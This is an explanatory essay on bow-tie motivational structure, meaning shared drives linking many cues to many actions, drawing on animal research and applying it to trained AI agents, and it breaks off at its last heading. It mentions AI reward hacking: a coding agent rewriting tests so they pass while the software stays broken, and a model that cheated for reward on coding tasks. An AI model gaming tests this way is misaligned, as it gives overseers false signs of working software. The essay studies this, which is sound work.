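# Bow-tie motivational structure in learned agents and its effect on how goals generalize

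## What a bow-tie structure of motivation is

Hunger has many causes and many remedies. An empty stomach, the smell or sight of food, or the usual hour for a meal can make someone hungry, and they can then cook, order a delivery or buy something from a shop. A single internal state links the causes to the remedies, and people in that state act in much the same way whatever made them hungry.

Biologists use the term bow-tie, or hourglass, for a system in which many inputs pass through a few shared intermediates, which then produce many outputs. The shared intermediates are called the waist. In a bow-tie structure of motivation, the waist consists of drives. A drive is an internal state that varied cues can trigger, that varied actions can satisfy, and that causes the behaviour between the trigger and the satisfaction. Fan-in is the convergence of many cues on a drive, and fan-out is the spread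 from a drive to many responses.

The phrase "bow-tie structure of motivation" combines a term from systems biology with an old idea in psychology, and doesn't name an established school. In systems biology, a cell's metabolism is a bow-tie because it breaks many foodstuffs down into a small set of common molecules and builds its products from those. The idea from psychology is drive, which psychologists of the mid-twentieth century treated as an "intervening variable", a quantity that nobody observes directly, standing between what an experimenter does to an animal and what the animal does next. Writers on AI safety also use the word "drive", sometimes for something else. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The alignment problem*, "innate drives" are signals that ought to track how well an AI follows its designer's intentions. Here, drives are states that training might produce whether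 or not anybody designed them.

### Goals, and why their shape matters

Suppose a company trains a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software on its own, and rewards it whenever a program passes its automated tests. The intended goal is working software. Getting the tests to pass is a proxy goal, because it earns the same reward as the intended goal in training but differs from it elsewhere, such as on a computer where the agent can edit the tests. Goal generalization refers to which goal an agent pursues in situations unlike its training. If the agent skilfully rewrites the tests and leaves the program broken, that is goal misgeneralization.

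A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues only because it serves another goal. This distinction is separate from the one between proxy and intended goals. Passing tests, for example, is a proxy goal that could be either final or instrumental for the agent. The *AI Goals Forecast*, written for the AI 2027 scenario about the near future of AI, treats widely useful intermediate goals, such as knowledge, power and resources, as a special case of proxies. Keeping instrumental and proxy goals separate helps predict behaviour, because an agent that gathers resources purely as a means has no reason to continue once they stop helping, whereas one that wants resources for their own sake may carry on.

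Developers cannot test an AI in every situation that matters. The essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls the resulting problem "generalization without room for mistakes" and ranks it as the most fundamental one in controlling what AIs want. A waist would change the problem, because if one state drives a hundred behaviours, a new cue that triggers the state also triggers all hundred.

### Miller's thirst scheme

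Neal Miller (1909–2002), an American psychologist who tested whether rewards work by reducing drives, gave the clearest account of how a shared state simplifies a theory of motivation. In the 1950s he considered three ways of making a rat thirsty, which were withholding water, feeding it dry food, and injecting it with a salt solution. An experimenter can measure the result by how much water the rat drinks, how much bitter quinine it tolerates in the water before refusing it, or how fast it presses a lever that delivers water. Tying every treatment directly to every measure takes nine links, but a theory needs only six if all three treatments act on one state, thirst, which then acts on all three measures.

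With *n* causes and *m* effects, the direct scheme requires *n* × *m* links and the scheme with one shared state requires *n* + *m*. For ten cues and ten actions, that is 100 links versus 20. Adding an eleventh cue requires ten new links in the direct scheme but only one in the shared-state scheme. Animals do acquire new cues. The review *Thirst and Drinking Paradigms* reports that a neutral stimulus comes to elicit drinking after repeated pairing with treatments that cause thirst, such as water deprivation or salt injection.

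The saving depends on having few shared states that each serve many cues and actions. Two causes and two effects need four links with or without a shared state between them. If every cue and every action connects to each of *k* shared states, the number of links is *k* × (*n* + *m*), so in the ten-by-ten case five drives would need 100 links, as many as direct connections.

### When the evidence justifies a shared state

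Treating thirst as a single state between treatments and a rat's behavior is justified only if the measures of that behavior rise and fall together. In the simplest version, treatment *i* raises thirst by an amount *a<sub>i</sub>*, measure *j* changes by *b<sub>j</sub>* for each unit of thirst, and the effect of the treatment on the measure is the product *a<sub>i</sub>b<sub>j</sub>*. In an invented example, deprivation adds three units of thirst, dry food adds two, and each unit adds 4 millilitres of drinking and 10 lever presses a minute. Deprivation then produces 12 millilitres and 30 presses, dry food produces 8 and 20, and the ratio between the measures is the same for both treatments. The number of independent patterns in a table of such effects is its rank, which sets the narrowest possible waist in a linear network. Real responses curve and level off, so the ratios won't be exact,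 but a treatment that increases drinking and reduces lever pressing cannot be working through thirst alone.

Miller encountered this kind of failure in rats. *Neal E. Miller* (Coons, 2014) describes how damage to one small region of the hypothalamus, a structure at the base of the brain, made rats overeat until they were obese; one weighed 1,080 grams. Judged by intake alone, they would have seemed extremely hungry. Yet they worked less hard for food than normal rats and were less willing to eat food that tasted bad. Miller concluded that an experimenter needs several measures before inferring any underlying state.

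Incentives also complicate the comparison. In *Hydration level is an internal variable for computing motivation*, Minamimoto, Yamada and colleagues (2012) studied monkeys working for water and treated an outcome's value as depending on both the reward offered and the animal's internal drive. A better reward can raise lever pressing with no change in thirst, so we should expect the measures to change together only when the rewards stay the same.

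When the direct scheme fits the data somewhat better, a standard statistical criterion due to Akaike can be used to weigh that better fit against the simplicity of the bow-tie. It scores a model by the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the data at its best fit, minus the number of adjustable parameters. Sober's *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds* applies the criterion to experiments in which a low-ranking chimpanzee tends to go for food that a dominant one has not seen. One model runs all the circumstances (a barrier in the way, the dominant chimpanzee absent when the food was hidden) through a single belief about what the dominant chimpanzee saw, and has two parameters. The other gives each circumstance its own belief and has six. The six-parameter model therefore wins only if it makes the data more than e<sup>4</sup>, or about 55, times as probable. If every link in the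 ten-by-ten case carries one parameter, the direct scheme wins only if the logarithm of its probability for the data is more than 80 units higher.

Sober points out that only adjustable parameters matter to the score, so counting links is a fair guide to complexity only when the links can vary independently. The criterion estimates how well a model will predict new data, and a false model can sometimes predict better than a true one. Clatterbuck therefore concludes in *Using causal models to think about mindreading* that model selection can show the advantages of using an intermediate state but doesn't provide a way to test whether the state exists.

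A more direct test holds the cue constant and compares two responses. *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading* (Sober, 2018) argues that no amount of frequency data on one stimulus and one response can distinguish a chain with a hidden state from a chain without one, but that data on two responses can. Among rats that have all gone without water for 24 hours, those that drink unusually much should also press the lever unusually often if both behaviours depend on a shared thirst that varies from rat to rat. If deprivation instead affects each behaviour through a separate link, the two behaviours should be uncorrelated among these rats. The test cannot detect a shared thirst if 24 hours of deprivation produces exactly the same thirst in every rat, as it might, because there would be no variation in thirst to produce a correlation. Sober's earlier calculation assumes that circumstances fix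 the hidden state completely, so the two arguments rely on different assumptions.

Andrews (2016), in *Snipping or Editing?*, raises an objection that applies to any drive: a correlation shows that something is shared, but not what it is. In the chimpanzee case, an animal with no notion of minds could still group opaque tunnels and quiet trapdoors together as ways of avoiding detection, and its choices would correlate just as they would if it understood minds. Similarly, a rat that drinks more and presses a lever more might be thirsty or just more awake. Checking whether the same rats also eat more and run more would help distinguish these explanations.

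### How trained agents come by their insides

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers used to predict what comes next in a text. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text, adjusting the numbers to give a higher probability to the word that actually came next. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour developers want, typically an assistant answering users. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

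None of these steps writes a goal into the network. Scores depend on what the model does, and networks with quite different internal structures can behave the same way. For example, a network that holds a hundred separate links from situations to actions would get the same scores on the training tasks as one that might route the same hundred through a shared state.

Researchers can, however, look inside a model and change its internal state, which Miller could not easily do with thirst. For every piece of text the model processes, each layer produces a list of numbers, often thousands long. An activation direction is a pattern across those numbers that corresponds to a concept or state. One common way to find a direction is to average the lists over texts where the state is present and subtract the average over texts where it is absent. If *h* is the list and *v* is the direction scaled to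 length one, the dot product *h·v* is a single number that measures how strongly the state is present.

A probe is a simple measurement that reads a concept or state from the network's internal values. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it. In steering, the researcher replaces *h* with *h* + *αv* while the model runs, choosing *α* to push the state up or down, and checks whether behaviour changes. Replacing *h* with *h* − (*h·v*)*v* removes the reading along *v*.

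### Six tests for a drive

It is circular to explain behaviour by a drive inferred only from that behaviour. Schultheiss and Wirth (2018) give the example of an aggression drive whose only evidence is the aggressive acts it is supposed to explain. Six tests, taken together, require more evidence than this.

1. Fan-in. Cues with little in common should raise the same internal state. For a rat these might be dry food, salt and a learned signal. For a coding agent they might be a failing test, a complaint from a user and a looming deadline, and the wording should differ enough that a probe cannot succeed by spotting a repeated phrase.

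2. Fan-out. The state should alter several unlike actions, all in a direction that serves the same end. Miller's obese rats failed here, since they ate more but worked less.

3. Causal mediation. The cue should affect behaviour by way of the state. Raising the state with no cue present ought to produce the behaviour, and holding it down ought to rob the cue of its effect. Miller's laboratory managed the first half with hunger. *Neuroscience*, a page on a website about Miller's work, describes a hypothalamic site where electrical stimulation made rats feed at once, with the other signs of true hunger. Oddly, the rats would also press a lever to switch the current on, which is hard to square with hunger as something an animal wants to be rid of. In a network, steering and removal cover both halves.

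4. Persistence. The state should outlast the cue. A person who walks past a bakery is still hungry two streets later. This test is awkward for language models, because the cue usually stays in the text and the model can consult it afresh at each step. The experimenter has to delete the cue, or block later steps from reading it, and then see whether the state remains.

5. Satiation. The state should fall once the agent has obtained what the drive seeks, by whatever means it arrived. Psychologists built this into the definition early on: *Eating and drinking as a function of maintenance schedule* lists satiation next to deprivation and the measurement of behaviour among the operations behind the concept. For a coding agent, the experimenter could have somebody else finish the job and check whether the agent stops.

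6. A switch of means. When the usual action no longer works, the agent should turn to another that serves the same end.

Satiation in real animals is less clear-cut than the definition suggests. Coons describes an experiment by Miller and Kessen in which hungry rats learned the correct turn in a maze when their only reward was food delivered by tube into the stomach, which looks like pure drive reduction. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* collects much weaker results. In some studies rats did not press a lever for stomach feeding at all, and where they did, they earned only about 30% of their normal calories. Dogs that received their daily calories through a vein kept eating. Taste evidently contributes a good deal to satisfying hunger. If satiation required every measure to fall completely, hunger would not qualify, so a partial fall has to count.

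A switch of means also needs careful interpretation, because a ranked list of habits can produce one. In Miller and Dollard's theory of learning, as EBSCO's *Neal E. Miller and John Dollard's S-R theory* explains, an unrewarded response gradually weakens until the next response in the hierarchy takes over. An agent could work down such a list without any state that represents what the actions are for. An action the agent has never practised for that end would be stronger evidence of such a state. Wallace looked for one by letting rats with free access to water encounter dental pledgets, some dry and some soaked. Wallace then deprived the rats of water and offered the pledgets again, to see whether they would use them to get water at the first opportunity, without trial and error.

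### Reflexes, concepts and instrumental goals

A reflex links a narrow set of stimuli to a fixed response. A tap below the kneecap makes the leg kick. The kick doesn't continue after the tap, and if a strap holds the leg down, no other movement replaces it. Reflexes are easy to rule out, since most of the six tests exclude them.

Mistaking concepts for drives is a more serious source of error in language models. A model that reads a story about a starving sailor will represent hunger. Many different descriptions produce this representation, and the model uses it in many different sentences, which is a kind of fan-in and fan-out. But this does not show that the model wants food or anything else. Similarly, a direction for "danger to oneself" may mark the topic of the text without affecting the model's own choices. Mediation and satiation are the main ways to tell a concept from a drive. Steering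 a concept should change what the model talks about, while steering a drive should change what it tries to bring about when it acts.

Instrumental goals are harder still, because they can have the full bow-tie shape. Many needs prompt people to seek money, many activities bring it in, and a person who loses one source of income looks for another. All six tests might come out positive for someone who cares about money only for what it buys. An instrumental goal can be distinguished by its dependence on a further end. If the agent gets that end directly, or the means becomes useless for reaching it, a purely instrumental pursuit should stop once the agent notices.

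Learning can shift the border. Miller and Dollard counted fear and the desire for money as learned drives. Coons describes the experiment behind the claim about fear. Miller shocked rats in the white half of a box until they ran through a door to the black half. Later, with the shocks switched off and the door shut, the rats learned to turn a small wheel that opened it. Miller interpreted this as a new drive, because reducing fear was enough of a reward to teach the rats a new action. But a rat that still expected a shock would also turn the wheel to avoid it, so wheel-turning alone cannot show whether the rats were motivated by reducing fear itself or by avoiding a shock.

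## The case for shared drives, and the animal evidence behind it

The case for shared drives starts from problems that look different but have the same solution. A mouse that sees a hawk's shadow, smells a fox or hears another mouse's alarm call does well to stop feeding, find cover and stay alert. If all these signs of danger trigger one state of alarm, and that state triggers the responses, then improving any response helps against every danger. A mouse that gets better at reaching its burrow when a fox is near also gets better at escaping hawks. If it had a separate rule for each danger, it would have to improve each rule separately.

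Shared drives have two advantages that counting links, as in Miller's scheme, leaves out. A shared state keeps responses consistent. If separate rules controlled a mouse's legs and its heart, the mouse could freeze while its body prepared to run. A shared state also lets one change alter many behaviours at once. An animal short of water should pay more attention to everything that leads to water, and a single thirst signal can cause this without a separate adjustment for each cue.

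The same reasoning applies to trained agents. A coding agent runs into missing files, expired passwords and programs that crash, and a few responses help with all of them, such as reading the error message, trying another route or asking the user. An agent that reaches those responses through one internal state, roughly "something is blocking the task", needs less experience to cope with a new kind of obstacle. Training on enough varied tasks should therefore produce such states, as evolution did.

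The last step of the argument is the weakest, because a structure can be useful without being easy for training to reach, and other structures may score just as well. The animal evidence helps because it shows that one optimizing process, evolution, did produce shared states, and shows when it didn't.

### A bottleneck in the midbrain

The neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs gives the most explicit account of a bow-tie in animal behaviour in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression* (2026). He uses "emotion" for a state that causes certain behaviour, whether or not the animal feels anything. In vertebrates, information about predators, rivals and mates converges on structures deep in the brain, including the amygdala and the hypothalamus. It then funnels into the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region that coordinates breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and whole sequences of action such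 as freezing and fleeing. The periaqueductal grey is therefore the waist of the bow-tie, which Adolphs calls the bottleneck.

When a hawk threatens a mouse, cells in the superior colliculus, a midbrain region with direct input from the eye, respond more strongly as the dark shape overhead grows or an alarm call gets louder. Their activity tracks how close the danger is, whether the mouse saw it or heard it. Cells in the periaqueductal grey receive that signal, and when it passes a threshold, the mouse runs or freezes, depending on how near it is to a hiding place.

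Researchers first mapped the outputs by injecting stimulating chemicals into the region in rodents. Activity in the lateral part goes with active defence, a faster heart rate and higher blood pressure. Activity in the lower, ventrolateral part goes with freezing, hiding, a slower heart rate and lower blood pressure. Each part therefore controls a coordinated set of behaviours and bodily changes rather than a single muscle. The bottleneck also has separate compartments for responding to predators and to threatening members of the animal's own species, so "fear" is probably several states.

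Much animal behaviour also evolved without a waist. Crayfish and squid escape using command neurons, a small set of cells (sometimes just one) that sets off a complete movement, which is fast, all-or-none and closely tied to its trigger. Adolphs argues that these circuits lack fan-in and fan-out, and says the same of hunting in young zebrafish, even though the hunt is coordinated and sustained. So a dedicated circuit seems to be enough where one kind of event calls for one quick response, and we should expect the same of an AI agent trained on a narrow task.

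In Adolphs's view, emotions lie between reflexes, which are too narrow and rigid, and deliberate action, which is too slow for threats such as a charging tiger. He suggests that emotions evolved when brains became able to pick out what related challenges have in common. This is close to the argument from shared solutions, but adds the condition that the animal has to act quickly. An AI agent that can reason for several minutes before each action has less need of something between reflex and deliberation, although a shared state could still save it from working out the same answer repeatedly.

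Adolphs describes the fan-in and fan-out scheme as a simplification, because feedback runs between all these regions, and the cortex can intervene in them. He also doesn't count hunger or thirst as emotions, since they are not about something in the environment. The anatomy he describes therefore supports shared states mainly for defence and aggression, so the case for hunger-like drives needs other evidence.

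One of Adolphs's examples concerns the difference between a concept and a drive. Disease had destroyed the amygdala on both sides of patient S.M.'s brain. S.M. could still describe fear perfectly well, including its causes and how frightened people behave, but handled snakes and spiders without any sign of fear and did not learn to fear a signal that preceded something unpleasant. Adolphs remarks that, in this respect, S.M. had just what a large language model would have.

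### Recordings from the mouse hypothalamus

Anatomy shows where signals could converge, but recordings are needed to show that they form a single state. Three studies from David Anderson's laboratory at the California Institute of Technology looked for such a state in part of the ventromedial hypothalamus. Earlier experiments there had used optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light. Activating neurons of one type made male mice attack, and silencing them blocked natural attacks. Yet few of these neurons fired specifically during an attack.

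In *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* (2023), Nair, Karigo and colleagues proposed that the information lies in the whole population of neurons. They analysed recordings made with tiny head-mounted microscopes while six male mice met intruders. They fitted a model that compressed the activity into seven or eight numbers and described how each changed over time. The model received no labels for what the mice were doing.

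One of the numbers faded far more slowly than the rest, with a time constant of over 100 seconds in one mouse. If a quantity has time constant *τ*, a fraction e<sup>−*t*/*τ*</sup> of it remains after *t* seconds without input. With a time constant of 100 seconds, 82% of the effect of an input remains after 20 seconds, so a second input then adds to most of the first. With a time constant of 5 seconds, only 2% remains. A line attractor is a system that stays at whatever point along a line its inputs have moved it to. The one in the hypothalamus is approximate because its activity slowly decays.

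This slow number rose as the fights escalated. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.30 while the mice sniffed an intruder, 0.66 while they mounted it to assert dominance and 0.82 while they attacked. A threshold on this number alone separated sniffing from attack with an F1 score of 0.89, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. None of the other numbers did better than chance. Across 14 mice, differences in the time constant accounted for 77% of the variation in how much time the animals spent attacking.

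Of the six tests for a drive, this state clearly passes the test for persistence. It stayed high after the experimenters removed the intruder and faded over tens of seconds. When a second intruder arrived, the activity jumped and then returned to nearly the same point on the line. The evidence for fan-out is partial, because sniffing, mounting and attacking are different acts but all belong to one escalating encounter. The evidence for fan-in is weaker still, because all the cues came from male intruders. The study did not test satiation or a switch of means, and it does not establish mediation because nobody had manipulated the slow component itself.

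Nair and colleagues found a different pattern in the neighbouring medial preoptic area, which helps control mating. Neurons there fired in quick sequences tied to particular acts, and no slowly changing quantity appeared during either mating or fighting. The researchers suggest that this area selects actions while the ventromedial hypothalamus sets the intensity of a motive. If so, the same brain can have both a shared state and separate action rules, and finding one is not evidence against the other. Even within the ventromedial hypothalamus, the slow states for mating and fighting used mostly different cells, with about 8% overlap.

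Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, set out to manipulate the slow component. To aim light at individual neurons, they had to hold a mouse's head still, which prevented it from fighting, so they had it watch other mice fight instead. They had found in freely moving mice that about 70% of the neurons behind the slow component were the same whether the animal watched a fight or took part in one.

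After taking away the fighting mice, the researchers activated five neurons that contributed strongly to the slow component, in two-second pulses 20 seconds apart. Each pulse left the slow component's activity higher than before, until it levelled off after the third. Activating five neurons from a faster component produced only a brief rise, which faded before the next pulse, and activating randomly chosen neurons changed neither component. The slow build-up therefore arises at least partly within the hypothalamus, rather than entirely from a slow signal elsewhere. Activating a single slow-component neuron also raised activity in others, and in mice where these links were stronger, the state faded more slowly.

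This is strong evidence for persistence, because the cue was gone and the experimenters supplied the input themselves. It is also some evidence for fan-in, because watching a fight and being in one produce much the same state. It does not establish mediation, because activating the neurons produced no obvious change in the restrained mice's behaviour. The "causal evidence" in the title is therefore about what sustains the state, and provides little information about what the state does. Perhaps activating five neurons in a restrained animal is too little to show an effect. Older experiments provide better evidence on behaviour. In those, mice went from sniffing to mounting to attacking as the light got brighter, but the light activated fast and slow cells together.

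### Mating, interruption and completion

In *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor*, Liu, Nair and colleagues (2024) recorded a different group of cells in the same part of the hypothalamus in 15 female mice. Here too, one component of their activity was much slower than the others, with an average time constant of about 111 seconds, compared with 25 seconds for the next slowest. It rose over repeated contact with the male and stayed high through pauses in copulation that averaged 14 seconds.

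To create longer pauses, the team used light to put the males into a defensive state, which stopped all mating behaviour for one to five minutes. Activity in the females remained elevated for minutes during these pauses, but it dropped immediately after ejaculation. Contact with the male stops in both cases, so the difference suggests that the state responds to completion and not just to the end of stimulation. No other hypothalamic study comes closer to showing satiation. A full test would also require the state to fall when the animal reaches the same end by another route, and this experiment had only one route.

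Hormones controlled whether the state appeared. In four females followed over their reproductive cycle, the slow component disappeared on unreceptive days even though males still mounted them. Removing the ovaries eliminated it, and hormone injections restored it. The same contact can therefore drive the state on one day but not on another, much as the smell of food has little effect on someone who has just eaten.

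The fan-out looks narrower. Across 50 mating trials, activity in the slow component accounted for 62% of the variation in the time females spent on accepting behaviour, such as holding a receptive posture, but did not correlate with how much they approached or sniffed the male. A broad drive to mate would presumably have increased approaches too, so "receptivity" is a safer name for this state than "sex drive".

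None of the three studies included a switch of means. Nair and colleagues cite earlier work linking the ventromedial hypothalamus to animals' willingness to perform a learned action for the chance to fight, which gives some support for a shared drive. An experiment could test mediation and a switch of means together by raising only the slow component and then giving the mouse an unfamiliar way to reach a rival.

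### Salt and the repulsive lever

A drive should also change what an animal wants when the animal's needs change. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested this in rats. They implanted tubes to squirt solutions directly into the rats' mouths. Before each squirt of salt water, three times as salty as the sea, a metal lever came out of the wall and a tone played. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, came before sugar water, and a third lever was followed by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats shrank from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall, and approached and nibbled the sugar lever.

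The experimenters then gave the rats drugs that produce the bodily signals of sodium deficiency. Laboratory food contains plenty of salt, so the rats had never experienced these signals. The next day the levers appeared without any solution. When the salt lever first appeared, the rats went to it, sniffed it and gnawed it, and they pressed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever didn't change, and they continued to ignore the third lever, so the drugs had not simply made them more active or more interested in levers in general.

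Ordinary reward learning cannot explain this. A simple model stores one value *V* for each cue and updates it after each outcome by the rule *V* ← *V* + *α*(*r* − *V*), where *r* is how good the outcome was and *α* is the learning rate. If *r* is −1 for each salty squirt, fifty squirts bring *V* close to −1, where it stays until another outcome arrives. The rats tasted no strong salt between the injections and the test, so the model predicts that they would keep avoiding the lever.

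The rats' behaviour makes sense if the brain keeps what the lever predicts separate from the current value of salt. Let *p* be the strength of the link from the lever to salt, and *u* the value of salt given the body's sodium level. The pull of the lever is then *p* × *u*. Training brings *p* close to 1 and leaves *u* at −1, so the lever repels. Sodium depletion raises *u* to, say, +1, and the lever immediately attracts, although *p* has not changed. Because all cues for salt share *u*, their pull increases at the same time. This fits older experiments described in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, in which sodium-deprived rats drank bitter or sour liquids that had previously been mixed with salt, even though they had not yet tasted salt while deprived.

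So the drive changed the lever's value, although learning had supplied the link between lever and salt. Intervening on the need changed the response to an identical cue, which is good evidence of causal mediation. There is also support for satiation, because the lever partly lost its appeal again once the rats had recovered their sodium balance, without any further taste of the strong solution. The depleted rats also drank far more salt water in their home cages, nearly 21 millilitres compared with under 3 before, which is consistent with fan-out. The experiment provides little evidence about a switch of means, because gnawing a metal lever doesn't produce salt and much of the rats' new motivation was directed at the cue itself.

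Salt might be a special case. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found that salt lowered the activity of dopamine neurons below its resting level in normal rats and raised it above that level in sodium-depleted rats, with larger peaks than sugar produced. The researchers know of no other food that can punish or reward an animal depending on its bodily state. Hunger more often makes food only somewhat more or less attractive, which would be harder to distinguish from ordinary learning.

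### Byrnes's account of innate drives

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, uses the salt experiment to explain how fixed drives could control a mind that learns almost everything else. He divides the brain into two systems. One, which includes the cortex, learns a model of the world and proposes plans. The other, centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely innate. It evaluates each plan against the body's needs and sends back signals that strengthen the plans that meet them.

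The genes cannot specify which pattern in the cortex will stand for "the lever that comes before salt", because that pattern forms only through experience and differs between rats. Byrnes proposes that learned predictors connect the cortex to the innate system. Each time salt reaches the tongue, a predictor adjusts so that whatever cortical pattern came just before will produce the signal "salt is coming". The innate system can respond to this signal without decoding the cortical pattern.

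When a sodium-depleted rat sees the lever, the cortex generates a plan to go to it, the predictor signals that salt is coming, and the innate system, detecting low sodium, lets the plan go ahead. The rat need not have enjoyed salt before. This picture appeals to Byrnes because designers of a future brain-like AI would be in the position of the genes, writing a small fixed system to guide a large learned one.

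Computer models show that such a design can work. In the simplest homeostatic agent, the drive is the distance *D* between the body's present state and its target, and the reward for an action is the fall in *D*. If sodium is four units too low and a mouthful of salt adds three, *D* falls from 4 to 1 and the reward is 3. If sodium is already on target, the same mouthful raises *D* from 0 to 3 and the reward is −3. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* adds a drive function of this kind to a standard reinforcement-learning agent to model how taste and need interact.

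But someone programmed the drive function into that agent, and the rat's drives came from its genes. The question about today's AI systems is whether training creates drives that nobody programmed, and the answer the analogy suggests depends on what training is compared to. If training corresponds to evolution and the trained network to the whole brain, innate drives are an encouraging precedent, because an optimizing process produced them without a designer. If training corresponds to learning within one lifetime, as in Byrnes's picture, the drives existed before training began, and the salt experiment is no evidence either way about whether learning could have created them.

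The first comparison fits the question better, but it also has a gap. Evolution worked on bodies whose sodium, water and energy levels rose and fell, so drives always had a changing need to track. A coding agent that earns the same reward for every passed test has no obvious counterpart to running low on salt. There is little reason to expect training to build a state that rises with need and falls with success unless the agent's tasks make one resource or goal matter more at some times than at others.

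### Measures that come apart

In the late 1950s, the British ethologist Robert Hinde attacked the idea of unitary drives. He argued that researchers tended to group behaviours by what they achieve, such as feeding or reproduction, and then assume that one internal variable controls the whole group. But different measures of the same supposed drive often agree poorly, because a treatment may affect some of the behaviours and not others. Hinde accepted that drives could be convenient early in an investigation. But he argued that a drive adds nothing to the explanation once researchers know the separate causes of each behaviour, and that relying on one may stop them from looking for those causes.

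Later work on reward has strengthened Hinde's point. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, a review by Kent Berridge, separates "liking", measured by facial reactions to a taste, from "wanting", measured by pursuit. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine no longer sought food, but still reacted to sweetness with the normal tongue movements. Stimulating dopamine pathways with an electrode made rats eat eagerly without increasing their signs of pleasure. As with Miller's obese rats, two supposed measures of the same hunger gave different results.

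Need on its own can also be a weak motive. Rats generally don't eat more in a place where they have repeatedly been hungry, but a food cue can make them eat even when they are full. Berridge therefore reads the salt experiment as evidence against the old drive theories, which treated a drive as an unpleasant state that pushes an animal to act. Brain measurements support his reading. In separate rats, Robinson and Berridge found that salt depletion combined with the salt lever increased a marker of neural activity by 1,700% in one part of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in pursuing rewards. Depletion alone produced smaller increases in fewer regions.

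These results rule out hunger as a single quantity that affects all of an animal's behaviour equally. They are less damaging to the bow-tie idea, which doesn't require drives to be unpleasant or to work without cues. A small number of shared states, such as one for wanting and one for liking, could still link many cues to many actions. In the salt experiment, for example, the change in need changed the value of the relevant cue without affecting the sugar lever. But each extra state reduces the saving that made the structure attractive. If careful measurement eventually showed that every behaviour had its own state, Hinde would have been right, and the waist would be an artefact of how researchers group behaviour.

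In experiments from the 1960s, stimulation through the same brain electrode could make rats eat, drink, mate or care for young. This suggests that hunger, thirst and other needs all use a general system of pursuit. The narrowest part of the motivational bow-tie may therefore not correspond to any familiar drive, and a researcher who searched an AI system only for states with everyday names could miss it.

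### Whether drives explain human values

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who has also worked on theories of the brain, argues that even if innate drives are real, human values are only loosely tied to them. People learn values such as justice or loyalty largely as concepts, through language and from one another. Innate rewards only partly determine which concepts come to feel good or bad, which is why people with similar hypothalamuses can hold opposite political or religious convictions.

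If Millidge is right, an agent's basic drives may be a poor guide to what it will pursue once it has a rich set of concepts. That would weaken any argument from rats to language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing and so have plenty of material for the kind of values Millidge describes. It wouldn't weaken the case for shared states, because a learned value such as loyalty can also respond to many situations and produce many actions, and so could serve as a waist without being specified by genes.

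Learned values do not replace drives either. A person on hunger strike still feels hungry, and food becomes more tempting as the days pass. Whether the person eats depends on a conviction that measuring their hunger would not reveal. The animal experiments include almost no cases like this, because the rats had no reason to refuse salt.

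## Three rival accounts: separate habits, one overall goal, or a played character

A coding agent that keeps finding its way around obstacles may not have a drive to do so. It could have hundreds of separate habits, each learned in its own setting. It could have one overall goal and work out each time that getting past the obstacle serves that goal. Or it could be playing a determined programmer, a character it has seen many times in human writing. All these agents might score equally well in training, so we have to tell them apart by how they behave outside training and by what happens inside them.

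### Habits that reward has strengthened

The AI researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope developed shard theory, which treats motives as computations that past rewards have strengthened in particular contexts. It starts from what a reward does to a network. In everyday speech a reward is something the recipient wants, but in training it is a number that the software uses to decide how much to change the network. In the simplest method, the change after each action is

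*θ* ← *θ* + *αR* ∇ log *π*(*a* | *s*)

*θ* is the network's adjustable numbers, *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability the network gives to action *a* in situation *s*, and *R* is the reward. The term ∇ log *π*(*a* | *s*) is the direction in which to move *θ* to make the action more likely, and *α* is a small constant. The reward only scales the step. The network does not need to receive *R* as an input, so it can learn from reward without representing it.

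Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever the robot puts trash in a bin. At that moment the network is processing trash, bins and arm movements, and the update strengthens computations such as "if trash is in the middle of view, grab it". The button played no part in the decision, so the robot doesn't develop a habit of seeking it. If the robot had been standing in a blue room, nobody would expect it to start seeking blue walls. Turner thinks there is no more reason to expect it to seek reward, unless the network already had computations about reward for the update to strengthen.

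The AI Alignment Forum's reference page *Shard Theory* defines shards as "contextually activated, behavior-steering computations", in both brains and artificial networks. CHAI's 2022 summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile activates a person's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to see the friend or tell a joke. These thoughts grow into a friendship shard, which influences decisions in situations involving friends.

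Pope extends the comparison with people in an interview on the podcast AXRP. Pope thinks most of a person's thinking comes from learning to predict sensory input, with a little reinforcement learning to direct it, which is also roughly how developers train language models. Pope adds that values influence which plans come to mind and then how people rank them. For example, someone wondering how to get their mother out of a burning building thinks of firefighters carrying her out, not of an explosion that throws her body clear. A researcher who looked only for a state that ranks plans would miss any value that works by keeping bad plans from coming to mind.

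Some trained models have motives that depend on context. Researchers at Anthropic produced one that cheated for reward on coding tasks but behaved as intended in conversation. AI 2027 uses the term "if-else compromise" for an AI that pursues one goal in some situations and a different goal in others. But a model with one motive for all of coding and another for all of conversation might have just two drives, rather than hundreds of separate habits.

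Turner's argument about reward is also weaker for language models than for a robot trained from scratch. A language model is trained on text about rewards, graders and training before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already reason about reward in ways that an update could strengthen. Turner acknowledged in 2025 having overlooked this in the original argument.

### When a shard is a drive

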